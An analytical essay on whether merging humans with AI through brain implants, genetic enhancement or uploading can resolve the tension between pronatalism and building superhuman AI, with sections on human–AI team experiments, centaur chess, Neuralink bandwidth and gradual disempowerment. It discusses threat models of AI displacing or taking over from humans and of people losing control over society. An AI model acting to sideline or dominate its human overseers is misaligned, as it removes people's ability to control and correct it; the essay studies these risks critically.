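# Merging with AI, enhancement and uploading as an answer to human replacement

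## The dilemma and the proposed way out

Some people argue that if artificial intelligence (AI) threatens to replace humans, humans should change as well. They propose three methods: connecting brains to computers, raising human intelligence through genetics, and copying minds onto computers. Two of the best-known builders of AI have helped start companies that work on the first. Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded Merge Labs, which launched in January 2026.

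Musk is also the clearest example of the underlying problem. He wants more humans. In October 2026, he responded to figures putting fertility in Italy and Japan at about 1.14 children per woman, below the roughly 2.1 a population needs to hold steady without migration. "It means entire countries and cultures will go extinct forever," he wrote, as IBTimes UK reported in *Elon Musk Warns Declining Birth Rates Could Threaten Entire Civilisations* (2026).

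Musk also builds AI himself, having launched xAI in 2023 and since merged it with his rocket company, SpaceX. In April 2026 he testified in a federal court in Oakland, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding promise to stay a nonprofit. He told the jury that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year and that it might one day kill everyone. Before the jury came in, the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, pointed out to the lawyers that Musk was, "despite these risks", building a company in the same field, according to *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026), a report by the news agency AP.

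The replacement dilemma is the conflict between wanting humanity to continue and multiply and building AI that could make humans dispensable or replace them. It is a problem for AI enthusiasts who also support pronatalism, the view that people should have more children, whether for economic, cultural, religious, genetic or moral reasons. The two goals are logically compatible, since a planet could hold billions more people as well as machines cleverer than any of them. The difficulty is what the extra people would do and who would be in charge.

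One way out of the dilemma is not to build the machines, though Altman thinks nobody can stop their development. Another is to accept replacement. Successionism is the view that it would be good, or acceptable, for AI to succeed humanity, and Musk attributes something like it to Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. According to The Ringer's *Elon Musk Takes the Stand for … Uh, Humanity?* (2026), Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page replied this would be fine as long as AI survived and called him a "species-ist" for taking the human side. This is Musk's own account of a private conversation with a rival. The remaining option is to change humans so that they can keep up with the machines.

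### The machines and the three routes

Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. This is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Musk described in court as AI "as smart as any human", and far higher than superhuman skill at one task. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), a philosophical study of AI as a means of human enhancement, mentions the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue could do nothing else, and chess players kept playing. The study adds that even a set of such narrow systems, each superhuman in its own field, could threaten many occupations.

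A brain–computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals to it, or does both. Some need surgery to place electrodes in the brain. Others pick up brain activity from outside the skull, with less detail and less risk.

Genetic enhancement means selecting embryos or editing genes to raise the expected ability of future people. It does nothing for the adults who choose it, because only their children are enhanced. Altman has written that people in Silicon Valley like to guess when humans and machines will merge, or else when AI "or a genetically enhanced species" will surpass humans. Genetic enhancement is one of the threats in that sentence, and whether it looks like a rescue probably depends on whose children get it.

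Uploading, or whole brain emulation, means scanning a brain and running a working model of it on a computer. The running model is called an upload.

### How much merging

Merger means joining a human mind to AI so closely that the two act as one agent. People use the word for almost anything that points in that direction, and founders such as Altman and Musk use it more loosely than most. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman wrote that the merge had started some years earlier, with phones telling people what to do and when, social media feeds determining how they feel, and search engines deciding what they think. He wrote that the process could end with electrodes in the brain, or with everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". A year before, he had told The New Yorker about the "full-on-crazy version", in which people upload their brains to the cloud. The Nation's *The “Merge”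 With AI Has Already Begun* cites this remark alongside the essay. In a 2018 television interview, reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk described phones, computers and watches as a "digital tertiary layer" that people already have on top of their own cognition.

So a claim about merger means little until the speaker states the degree. Five degrees cover most of what people have in mind:

1. **Using a chatbot.** The person asks, reads the reply and decides what to do with it. Closing the laptop ends the connection.
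2. **An implant that reads intentions.** Software turns brain activity into a command, such as the movement of a cursor. Signals travel outwards only.
3. **AI that feeds back into thought.** The device also writes to the brain, and the machine's output arrives as something like a perception or an idea instead of text on a screen.
4. **Replacement of brain tissue.** Artificial parts take over work that neurons used to do, perhaps a little at a time, until some of the person's thinking runs on hardware.
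5. **An upload.** No biological brain remains, and the model of the mind can connect to an AI as one program connects to another.

Genetic enhancement has no place on this scale, because a person with edited genes need have no link to any machine.

Erler and Müller's distinction between enhancements and tools helps to sort the lower degrees. An enhancement improves a person's functioning beyond the normal or adds a capability that people normally lack, while a tool gets the result without altering the person. Their example of a tool is the calculator, which multiplies for its users without making them better at multiplying. A chatbot looks like a tool on this test, though they note that some philosophers would dispute the line. A reading implant is a mixed case because it restores an ordinary ability, but does so with a computer, by a means that nobody has naturally. As for feedback into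 thought, Erler and Müller describe two-way interfaces as still in research and development, and those devices modulate brain activity with electric current, which is far from delivering an idea.

The founders shift between the two ends of the scale when they talk about merger. Their evidence that it is under way comes from phones and social media feeds, which are at the weak end, but the protection they hope for requires the strong end, where human and machine act as one. Consulting a chatbot all day doesn't make someone harder to replace, and an employer might conclude that it makes them easier to replace.

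### The founders' reasons

Musk has given much the same rationale since 2018. In the Axios interview he predicted that digital intelligence would far exceed biological intelligence, and he compared the human future with the present state of other primates. When *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than other primates, he said, it pushed them into small habitats and zoos. Neuralink's long-term aspiration was therefore "to achieve a symbiosis with artificial intelligence". His second reason, which has received less attention, was that symbiosis would spread intelligence around so that governments and large corporations could not monopolize it in purely digital form. He thought it would take "on the order of a decade".

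The comparison with apes shows that greater intelligence can bring power over a less intelligent species. It is weaker as a forecast, because gorillas did not design humans and had no say in what humans would want.

Musk repeated the rationale under oath eight years later. *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle* (Lopatto and Robertson, 2026) reports that he described Neuralink's long-term goal as "AI safety", reasoning that a close tie between humans and AI makes a good future for humanity more likely. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports the same goal and the phrase "AI-human symbiosis". The wording differs in the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026), where symbiosis would produce "an AI that is better for humanity", so the improvement is in the machine rather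 than in the humans. The implant, which in 2018 was meant to help people keep up, was by 2026 also meant to make the AI behave well. None of these reports includes an explanation from Musk of how a link to a human brain would restrain a system much more capable than the brain.

Altman's case in *The Merge* is more of an argument. Unless humans destroy themselves first, he wrote, superhuman AI is going to happen. If two species both want something that only one can have, in this case to be the dominant species "on the planet and beyond", they will come into conflict. Everyone should therefore want a single team whose members care about each other's well-being, and a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative he described is that humans serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution. (A bootloader is the small program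 that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.)

Altman made two assumptions that are open to doubt. The first is that AI will want to dominate, which is a major point of disagreement among people who worry about AI. The second is that merging humans and AI would end the contest between them, yet humans belong to one species and constantly fight over dominance. In his own picture, the members of the team avoid conflict because they care about one another. An implant would not obviously create that care, and if engineers could build an AI that cared about people, the danger would shrink without any merger.

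The language had softened by the time Merge Labs launched. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the company's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". OpenAI said it invested because technology becomes more useful each time people gain a more direct way to express intent, and because BCIs will let anyone interact with AI seamlessly. This explanation does not mention conflict between species. OpenAI also committed to working with Merge Labs on AI models for its research. Altman is a co-founder of Merge Labs "in a personal capacity", so he is on both sides of the deal.

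Alex Blania, another co-founder, went further in an interview for Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. He said he had become convinced that a device of this kind is "equally important as AGI itself", because it would make AGI meaningful to people by letting them use it to imagine and understand more. Blania worries that people will lack the ability to follow the very capable machines they own, while Musk's comparison to apes and Altman's to a rival species express a worry about control. A device might well address Blania's worry without addressing the worry about control.

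### What patients actually have

The products are medical, and Neuralink markets its chip on its website as a way to "restore autonomy to those with unmet medical needs", according to the Washington Examiner. In *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine cover story that shares its title with Altman's essay, the journalist Ashlee Vance profiled Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive the chip. Arbaugh had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, and he used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick in his mouth. On 28 January 2024 a surgeon opened his skull and a robot sewed electrode threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. On the scale above, this is an implant that reads intentions. It was meant to let him move a cursor by thinking about it, so that he could browse, send texts and play chess.

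For Musk, this is a first stage. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* reports that at Neuralink's launch event in 2019 he said the company aimed to cure serious diseases and eventually to make humanity's future safe "relative to AI". In the same article, Kenneth Shepard, a BCI researcher at Columbia University, explains why treating disease comes first. The US Food and Drug Administration approves an implant only when the benefits far outweigh the risks, and brain surgery is risky. A paralysed patient has a great deal to gain, but no device has yet been shown to give a healthy person enough benefit to justify the surgery.

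Merge Labs is at an earlier stage. It has raised $252 million from OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital, the entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others, and it hopes to use ultrasound and specially designed proteins to reach many more neurons than existing implants do. Core Memory judged that most of this technology does not yet exist in any form fit for a mainstream medical device, and Blania expects the work to take "many years". The company will begin with trials on patients. Its co-founder Sumner Norman argues that this work can lead to devices for everyone else because restoring functions and adding new ones lie on a continuum. That may be true of the hardware, but giving Arbaugh a cursor brings him closer to what most people can already do with a hand, and it is little evidence that an implant could help anyone think better. Blania said that, after speaking to scientists across the field,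 the founders concluded that "nothing right now is actually on the path" to where they need to be. That judgment includes Neuralink, though Blania was making the case for his own company.

### The argument in four premises

With the long-term aims separated from the products, the proposal comes down to an argument with four premises:

1. Once superhuman AI exists, humans who stay as they are will lose relevance.
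2. At least one of the three routes (BCIs, genetic enhancement or uploading) can prevent this.
3. It can do so in time, and for enough people.
4. Those who result are the humans whose continuation was wanted.

If all four hold, a pronatalist can welcome superhuman AI and still expect humanity to last. If any one fails, the dilemma stands.

"Relevance" in the first premise can mean being useful, having control, matching AI in ability, or being valued regardless of ability. The founders shift between these meanings, and the premise is much easier to believe in some senses than in others. On the second premise, Erler and Müller restate Musk's reasoning as saying that AI will make humans obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it. They add that the details of how this would happen are much less clear.

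The third premise is that the technology will arrive in time and reach enough people. Musk told the court that AI might overtake every human within about a year, but Blania expects the device alone to take "many years." Mikhail Shapiro, a Caltech professor and another co-founder of Merge Labs, wants as many people as possible to be able to use the technology. The Nation predicts that billionaires will keep uploading to themselves, citing mainly the gated communities and private bunkers they have now.

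The fourth premise is easy to overlook because the word "merge" suggests that both parties survive. But Altman wrote that humans will be the first species to design their own "descendants", and a descendant continues a line without being the ancestor. The Nation objects that uploads would have no bodies, would never age and could share memories at will, and would therefore be a new species of "digital posthumans". A posthuman is a being that descends from humans, biologically or by design, and greatly exceeds present human capacities. If the objection is right, uploading would be a form of human replacement, which it was meant to prevent.

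The sections that follow test the premises in this order, starting with what it would take for humans to stay relevant at all.

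## What staying relevant would require

Each of the four senses of relevance sets its own test, and it's common to pass one and fail another.

| Sense | Test | Someone who passes this test but fails another |
|---|---|---|
| Being useful | Does the work come out better with the person than without? | A skilled worker with no say in what the company makes |
| Having control | Can the person change what happens, and make the change stick? | A majority shareholder who couldn't do any job in the company |
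| Matching AI in ability | Can the person do the same intellectual work equally well? | A brilliant prisoner |
| Being valued regardless | Do others care for and protect the person for their own sake? | A newborn child |

The first premise of the argument for merger is that unchanged humans will lose relevance once superhuman AI exists. If relevance means matching AI in ability, this is true by definition. In the other senses, it is a prediction that could be wrong.

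People can still be valued for doing something that machines do better, as in chess. *The Grandmasters Who Never Read a Chess Book*, a newsletter article, notes that a phone now beats the world's best players, but 605 million people play casually and the number of grandmasters has more than tripled since Deep Blue's victory in 1997. However, the people who value human chess also control their own money and attention. If they lost that control, human players would depend on whoever had it. Being valued therefore protects people only while those who value them keep control, unless machines come to value people too.

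Matching AI in ability matters mostly as a way to stay relevant, and it may not be enough. A person who equalled the best AI but cost a thousand times as much to employ could still be out of work.

### The marginal-contribution objection

Merging with AI is meant to keep people useful by making them part of something as capable as AI. A merged human would presumably outperform an unaided one, but the relevant comparison is with the same AI working alone. Performance gives a reason to keep the human only if the pair produces more value than the AI would alone, and the difference is greater than the human's cost.

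A person who always defers to an AI does no harm but contributes nothing. A commenter on *Cyborg periods*, an essay from the ACS research group in Prague, made the point about harm using chess, where the human can play whatever move the engine suggests. To contribute, the human has to depart from the AI's advice when their own is better. If the human's advice is worse in 99.9% of cases, someone has to reliably pick out the remaining 0.1%, and this may be hard, a problem that was also raised in the discussion of the essay.

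In June 2026 roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, put the objection in terms of speed: the brain would be the slow part of a fast machine. A formula that programmers know as Amdahl's law shows how much a slow part matters. If a human does a share *h* of a job and a machine does the rest *s* times faster than a human would, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If a person keeps a tenth (h = 0.1) of a job that would take them 1,000 hours alone, and a machine does the rest 1,000 times faster (s = 1,000), the person's part takes 100 hours and the machine's takes 0.9. The total is 100.9 hours, a speed-up of about 9.9. An implant that doubled the person's speed would cut the total to 50.9 hours, a speed-up of about 19.6. If the machine did the whole job, it would take one hour, a speed-up of 1,000. To reach half that speed-up, the person would have to work at about 91 times their original speed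 or keep only about a thousandth of the job.

The example assumes that the machine can do the human's tenth just as well and 1,000 times faster. It also assumes that only speed matters and that the steps happen in sequence, leaving the machine idle while the human thinks. A machine with other jobs to do would waste less time, and a human who catches a serious mistake may be worth waiting for. The example also assumes that the human's speed can be doubled, but an implant might speed up communication without speeding up thought (the next section covers measured human information rates).

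The first assumption matters most. If the machine can't do the human's tenth of the job at all, removing the human leaves the job unfinished, and speeding up the human becomes the best investment available. By this arithmetic, brain–computer interfaces are worth investing in only as long as people do something indispensable.

### What people might still supply

Setting goals may be the part of the work that still needs humans. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an early 2024 essay by the AI policy writer Dean Ball, imagines that every person will be like the chief executive of a vast organisation of AI workers. People would then be limited by the number and quality of their goals, and by things like charisma, connections and access to energy, rather than by their technical skills. Choosing goals may take up very little of the work, so relying on humans for it might not slow things down much. But a chief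 executive doesn't need a brain link to the staff, and if goals are what humans contribute, ordinary conversation with the AI may be enough to convey them.

Legitimacy and responsibility are different because the human is part of the result. If a defendant is owed a judgment by other people, a machine can't provide it, even if it reaches a verdict faster. Someone also has to answer for a decision that goes wrong, and a program can't be imprisoned. This argument holds however capable machines become, as long as people still want human judges and have the power to insist on them. Merging with AI could weaken it, because if an implant supplied half of a judge's reasoning, the losing side would have grounds to question whether the verdict was the judge's own.

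People might also stay relevant through their knowledge of what people want. *Cyborg periods* grants that human preferences and feedback remain very valuable even when a well-aligned AI (one that does what people want of it) is far ahead, but leaves open whether to count this as teamwork. Part of Ball's case for fusion is that much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to write it down. He thinks a device that reads the brain might let AI systems draw on it. He also suggests that an AI with enough brain data might articulate a user's desires better than the user can. If so, the device would erode the advantage that made the person worth connecting to the AI.

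### Chess as a test case

After his defeat by Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov became the best-known advocate of playing with computers instead of against them. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he described the aim as the highest level of chess ever played. *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) quotes his account of a 2005 tournament open to any mix of humans and machines. Several groups of grandmasters entered, each with several computers, but two American amateurs running three computers won. Kasparov's explanation, reproduced in *Chess Match (11)*, was that the amateurs had a better way of working with their machines, which outweighed their opponents' superior chess knowledge and hardware.

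The evidence on how good these teams were is less clear than the story suggests. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to grade play from eight such tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, and compared it with engines of the same years playing alone. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, but did slightly worse than the engines when measured by the average size of their errors. *Modeling the Centaur*, an academic paper on human–machine teams, states without qualification that the teams outperformed the best humans and the best machines. It adds that players reported having relative advantages over their program even though it was already superhuman. If they were right, a human can add something to a stronger machine, at least for a while.

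The period was short. Tyler Cowen, an economist who had written about these teams, reported in *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) that engines had for years been too strong for the old strategy to make sense. The human had mostly decided which program to trust when programs disagreed, and a program now does that too. Cowen quotes a report on a system that switches between up to ten chess AIs and plays better than AlphaZero alone, which is one of the strongest of them. Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, puts engines at around 3600 on the Elo scale of playing strength. Replying to a reader, he passed on an expert's view that a world champion with unlimited time could hope for one draw in ten games.

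Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, still allows engines, and all the top players use them, according to a post in *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*. The world championship final after Edwards's ended in August 2025. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records 126 draws and ten wins, all ten because one of the players had died. Ten people shared the title. The result suggests that no finalist's own contribution was enough to beat another finalist. No engine competed alone, so the result doesn't show that a human adds nothing to an engine. A commenter on *Cyborg periods* complained that clear evidence on this is hard to find.

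People disagree about how far the lessons of chess apply elsewhere. Edwards's *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* treats the game as an early warning for other disciplines. The essayist Gwern expected that no useful pairing of human and machine would last more than ten years before the human became a liability, as avturchin (2018) reported in *Gwern about centaurs*. A commenter objected that chess, unlike most human activities, has a fixed set of moves and hides nothing from the players. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov should not have generalised from such games either. That's fair, but it weakens the pessimistic lesson from chess as much as the optimistic one.

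### Experiments on human–AI teams

Experiments outside chess cover more ordinary work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

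On average, the human-AI teams did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Teams outperformed both the human and the AI when the human was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

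Most of those systems predate the current kind of AI, so the same researchers have published an update. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover only generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Human-AI teams again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from just 171 comparisons, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers' final checks covered only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies and found the same pattern.

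Results varied widely around these averages. In the 2024 analysis, human-AI teams did slightly better than the better partner alone on tasks that involved creating something (g = 0.19), though the difference was not statistically significant, and worse on tasks that involved choosing between options. How people and machines share the work may also matter. In over 95% of the 2024 systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each side in advance. The update found better results where humans and AI divided the work, but Vaccaro and colleagues call that finding exploratory, and they did not correct for the number of factors they tested. The 2024 analysis also leaves out tasks that a human or an AI can do only with the other's help, where a partnership would have the most to offer.

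The split by relative strength is the most worrying result for the merger proposal. Superhuman AI would be the stronger partner at nearly all intellectual work, and human involvement lowered performance when the AI was stronger. A direct link to the AI might work better than the screens and keyboards the participants used, as a supporter of merger could argue. But if the explanation from the hotel reviews is right, the participants struggled to tell when the machine was wrong, and a faster connection would bring them its answers sooner without helping them judge those answers.

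### Losing control without a takeover

Someone could accept all this and still want to merge with AI for the sake of control. In a single company, a person can easily have control without being useful, as the shareholder does. But Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that across a whole society, control depends on usefulness much more than people realise.

In their account, economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well partly because people steer them explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need human labour and thought to run, which gives people implicit influence over them. A government that depends on taxes has to keep its citizens productive, and its soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Wages make up about 60% of US economic output and consumer spending about 70%, so the people who do the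 work are largely the people whose wishes the economy serves.

If AI takes over the work, people lose their implicit hold first, and that weakens their explicit one. A strike doesn't threaten a company that can run without the strikers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits starts to resemble an oil state, which can neglect its citizens because its money comes from elsewhere. This can happen without a hostile AI or a sudden leap in capability, if companies and governments simply make the choices that suit them under competitive pressure. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while losing their influence over events, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford food, land and energy in an economy that looks rich.

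This argument rests on incentives and historical parallels, so its strength depends on how close the parallels are. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, objects that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still did essential work, the implicit hold would survive. The objection is weaker here because the arrival of superhuman AI is already a premise of the replacement dilemma.

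Ball argues in his essay that merging with machines is the remedy. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant that grows to match a company of ten people, then a hundred, then a thousand, and he expects these systems to interact in ways that people may not understand in detail. He thinks strict limits on AI would require governments to police software worldwide, with a degree of surveillance he finds alarming. He concludes that augmenting the brain is "likely the only way we'll be able to keep up" with the resulting volume of information and invention.

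He has a mild form of fusion in mind. He focuses on devices that need no surgery, such as earphones that might one day pick up the brain's electrical activity, and he says a better user interface might be enough. He also admits that nobody knows whether any of this would let humans keep pace with AI.

Ball's argument doesn't distinguish understanding events from controlling them. Oversight is weak without understanding, but a well-informed person with no vote, property or authority can only watch. Ball also wants people to be free to refuse to merge. He expects those who merge to outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so", and concludes that the government will probably have to protect the people who opt out. That concession is awkward for his case. If a state can protect unaugmented people from much more capable merged ones, it might also be able to protect them from much more capable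 machines, and then merging is not the only way for people to keep some control over events.

### Control without merger

Law is the obvious alternative to merger. Governments could require human approval for critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue to pay for human participation. Kulveit and colleagues list such measures but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. Each one reduces the value AI could produce, and the larger the loss, the stronger the temptation to evade the measure. A country that adopted them alone might also fall behind countries that did not.

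Ownership looks more secure, because shareholders don't need any particular ability. If people owned the machines, they could live on the returns and direct the machines' work. But Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which owned a great deal at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. They also cite a warning from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that humans might become too weak to defend their property rights. The aristocracy's decline better illustrates relative than absolute disempowerment, since aristocrats lost their leading position but not everything. People who own no capital would need redistribution, so they would have to rely on the state as it stopped depending on them.

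A third possibility is to have AI systems act for people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that faithfully represent a person's interests and can keep up with competition that the person can't follow. They doubt that aligning each system with its user's or designer's wishes is enough, because many obedient systems working on separate tasks could still together produce a society nobody wants. That problem would remain if the systems were attached to brains. A merged person also has to be able to trust the AI half, just as a client has to trust a delegate, but would need surgery to get rid of it.

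Merging with AI has no clear advantage over a trustworthy delegate as a way of giving instructions. It might, however, restore people's implicit hold on society, because a society that depended on merged humans would have a reason to look after them. That protection would cover only the people who merged and anyone they chose to protect, and it would last only while the machines worked better with a human attached.

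## Brain–computer interfaces and the bandwidth argument

Musk thinks people communicate too slowly to be worthwhile partners for AI, and that a brain implant could keep them useful by increasing bandwidth, the amount of information a channel can carry each second.

Information, in the technical sense used here, is measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so each bit halves the number of possibilities. The information rate of a signal or action is the number of bits it provides per second.

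### Musk's argument in steps

Musk set out the argument in a 2024 interview, available as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. It has five steps:

1. Human output is slow. Averaged over 24 hours, a person communicates less than one bit per second.
2. AI output is fast. An AI could communicate at terabits per second, and a terabit is a trillion bits.
3. The mismatch pushes people out. Even a friendly AI would get "bored" waiting for a few words, and the exchange would be "like talking to a tree".
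4. An implant can widen the channel. Musk hoped for 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit (a million bits) within five years.
5. A wide channel ties AI to human will. People supply the purposes, and AI carries them out.

For the last step, Musk drew on a simple picture of the brain. The limbic system, a set of structures that evolved early, produces drives such as hunger and lust. The cortex, which thinks and plans, is much smarter, but it spends most of its effort on satisfying those drives. The digital layer of phones and computers serves both. In a benign future, he said, AI might be "simply trying to make the human limbic system happy".

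His figure for human output is too low. He reasoned that a day has 86,400 seconds and that nobody communicates 86,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a day. This counts each token as one bit, but a word usually carries several. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite a measurement of about 39 bits per second for speech across 17 languages. At that rate, 37 minutes of talking conveys 86,400 bits. His daily average also includes sleep, when people aren't trying to instruct an AI.

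The correction barely weakens Musk's argument, since 39 bits per second is still about 26 billion times slower than a terabit per second. His own target is a bigger problem, because a person with a megabit-per-second implant would still be a million times slower than the AI and would need eleven and a half days to send what the AI sends in a second. If slowness makes people like trees to an AI, the implant wouldn't change that.

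An implant can't save people by matching the speed of AI. It could still help if it let them convey everything they want to, which might take far less than a megabit per second.

### How an implant moves a cursor

Neuralink's device has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. Each electrode picks up the small electrical spikes that nearby neurons in the motor cortex produce when they fire.

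On the Lex Fridman Podcast, the Neuralink engineer Bliss Chapman explained that in this part of the brain the main signal is how often neurons fire. Suppose a neuron fires 10 times a second at rest, 30 times when the person tries to move a hand to the right, and 5 times when they try to move it to the left. A burst of 30 spikes a second is then evidence that the person wants to go right. A single neuron is unreliable, so a program called a decoder combines the evidence from all the working electrodes. In its simplest form, a decoder calculates

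velocity = W × r + b

where *r* is the list of current firing rates, *W* is a table of how strongly each electrode pushes the cursor in each direction, and *b* corrects for firing at rest. The program moves the cursor a short distance at that velocity, reads the neurons again and repeats the calculation many times a second.

The decoder has to learn the numbers in *W* from each user. First the user watches a cursor move and imagines making the same movement, so the program can pair firing rates with known directions. Then the user controls the cursor and aims at targets, and the program adjusts *W* on the assumption that the user was trying to go straight to each one. The result doesn't carry over directly to anyone else because, as Chapman pointed out, channel 345 in one person is next to a different neuron from channel 345 in another.

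A decoder doesn't last indefinitely even in the same person, because the recorded signals drift. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that participants used to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating. Neuralink has since trained its software on more than 50,000 hours of recordings, which cut this to about 10 minutes a week for some participants. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that a model from participant P9, with 99% of its parameters unchanged, beat P2's existing decoder. Brains may therefore have more in common than the channel numbers suggest, at least for movement. However, models trained on pooled data have yet to improve live use.

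### What 11.32 bits per second means

Neuralink measures cursor control with a game, which anyone can try with a mouse on Neuralink's *Play Webgrid* page. One square in a grid lights up and the player has to click on it, after which another lights up. The score depends on the size of the grid, the number of correct clicks minus mistakes, and how many types of click the player uses. Researchers usually calculate the rate for a grid task as

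rate = log₂(N − 1) × (correct − incorrect selections) / time

where *N* is the number of squares. The formula comes from typing with an on-screen keyboard, where one key is for deleting and every mistake costs an extra selection to undo.

In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second, which amounts to roughly one correct click per second in any version of the grid game. With 900 squares (30 by 30), each correct click conveys log₂(899), or about 9.8 bits, so the record would be about 1.15 net selections per second. The public game now has 1,225 squares (35 by 35), and at about 10.3 bits per click the record would be about 1.10 selections per second. More click types would increase the bits per selection and lower the pace further.

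For context on the record, Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* cites a 2017 Stanford trial with three volunteers. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) gives the early scores of Arbaugh, the first patient, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) includes Neuralink's figure for able-bodied people.

| Person and method | Bits per second |
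|---|---|
| Best volunteer in the Stanford trial, wired implant | 3.7 |
| Arbaugh, first research session | 4.6 |
| Arbaugh, by May 2024 | 8.0 |
| Able-bodied people, mouse | 8 to 10 |
| Neuralink engineers in 2024, mouse | about 10 |
| Participant P15 in 2026, implant | 11.32 |
| Chapman's personal best, mouse | 17 |

The progress matters a great deal to someone who can't move their hands, but it was uneven. Some of Arbaugh's threads slipped out of his brain in the weeks after surgery, and his score fell to about 2 until better software brought it back up.

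Neuralink says the new record beats most able-bodied people. This is consistent with the reported figures, but it compares the best participant's best result with everyone else's typical result. Chapman's best result with a mouse is about 50% higher than the record. The figures also come from Neuralink itself, and Chip.pl cautions against comparing them with other laboratories' results because tasks and scoring methods differ.

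Musk's forecast of a megabit looks very distant. The best implant score in the table rose by about 40% between May 2024 and October 2026, and it would have to double roughly every two months to reach a megabit by 2029. Chapman guessed that the limit for Webgrid is between 20 and 40. He also said that control improves roughly with the logarithm of the number of channels. If so, going from 1,000 channels to 2,000 would improve control about as much as going from 2,000 to 4,000. Extra channels also make control more reliable and let people map more imagined movements to commands.

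Bits in Webgrid are also a poor measure of will. They measure how precisely a person can point at targets, but the game selects every target and the player's only decision is to go along with it.

Someone who picked letters at 66 clicks a minute, the pace of the record on the larger grid, would write about 13 words a minute. Neuralink's speech implant, which decodes attempted speech, reached 75 words a minute with 5.8% errors in one participant's first week, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). English text carries only about one bit per character once its predictability is taken into account, so 75 words a minute is around 6 bits per second. On paper, the speech implant therefore has about half the information rate of the record clicking device, even though it writes almost six times as fast.

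Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports that participants typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining moving ten fingers, each standing for a letter. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes another system that lets a man with a spinal cord injury type 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. All these speeds are slower than ordinary conversation, but Musk posted on 30 October 2026 that the Neuralink implant's output "will vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years", as El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports.

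### Is the limit in the channel or in thought?

Musk's promise depends on people having much more to express than their mouths and hands can convey. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister challenged this idea in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). They surveyed tasks involving typing, movement, perception and memory, and found that people perform them at around 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion bits per second.

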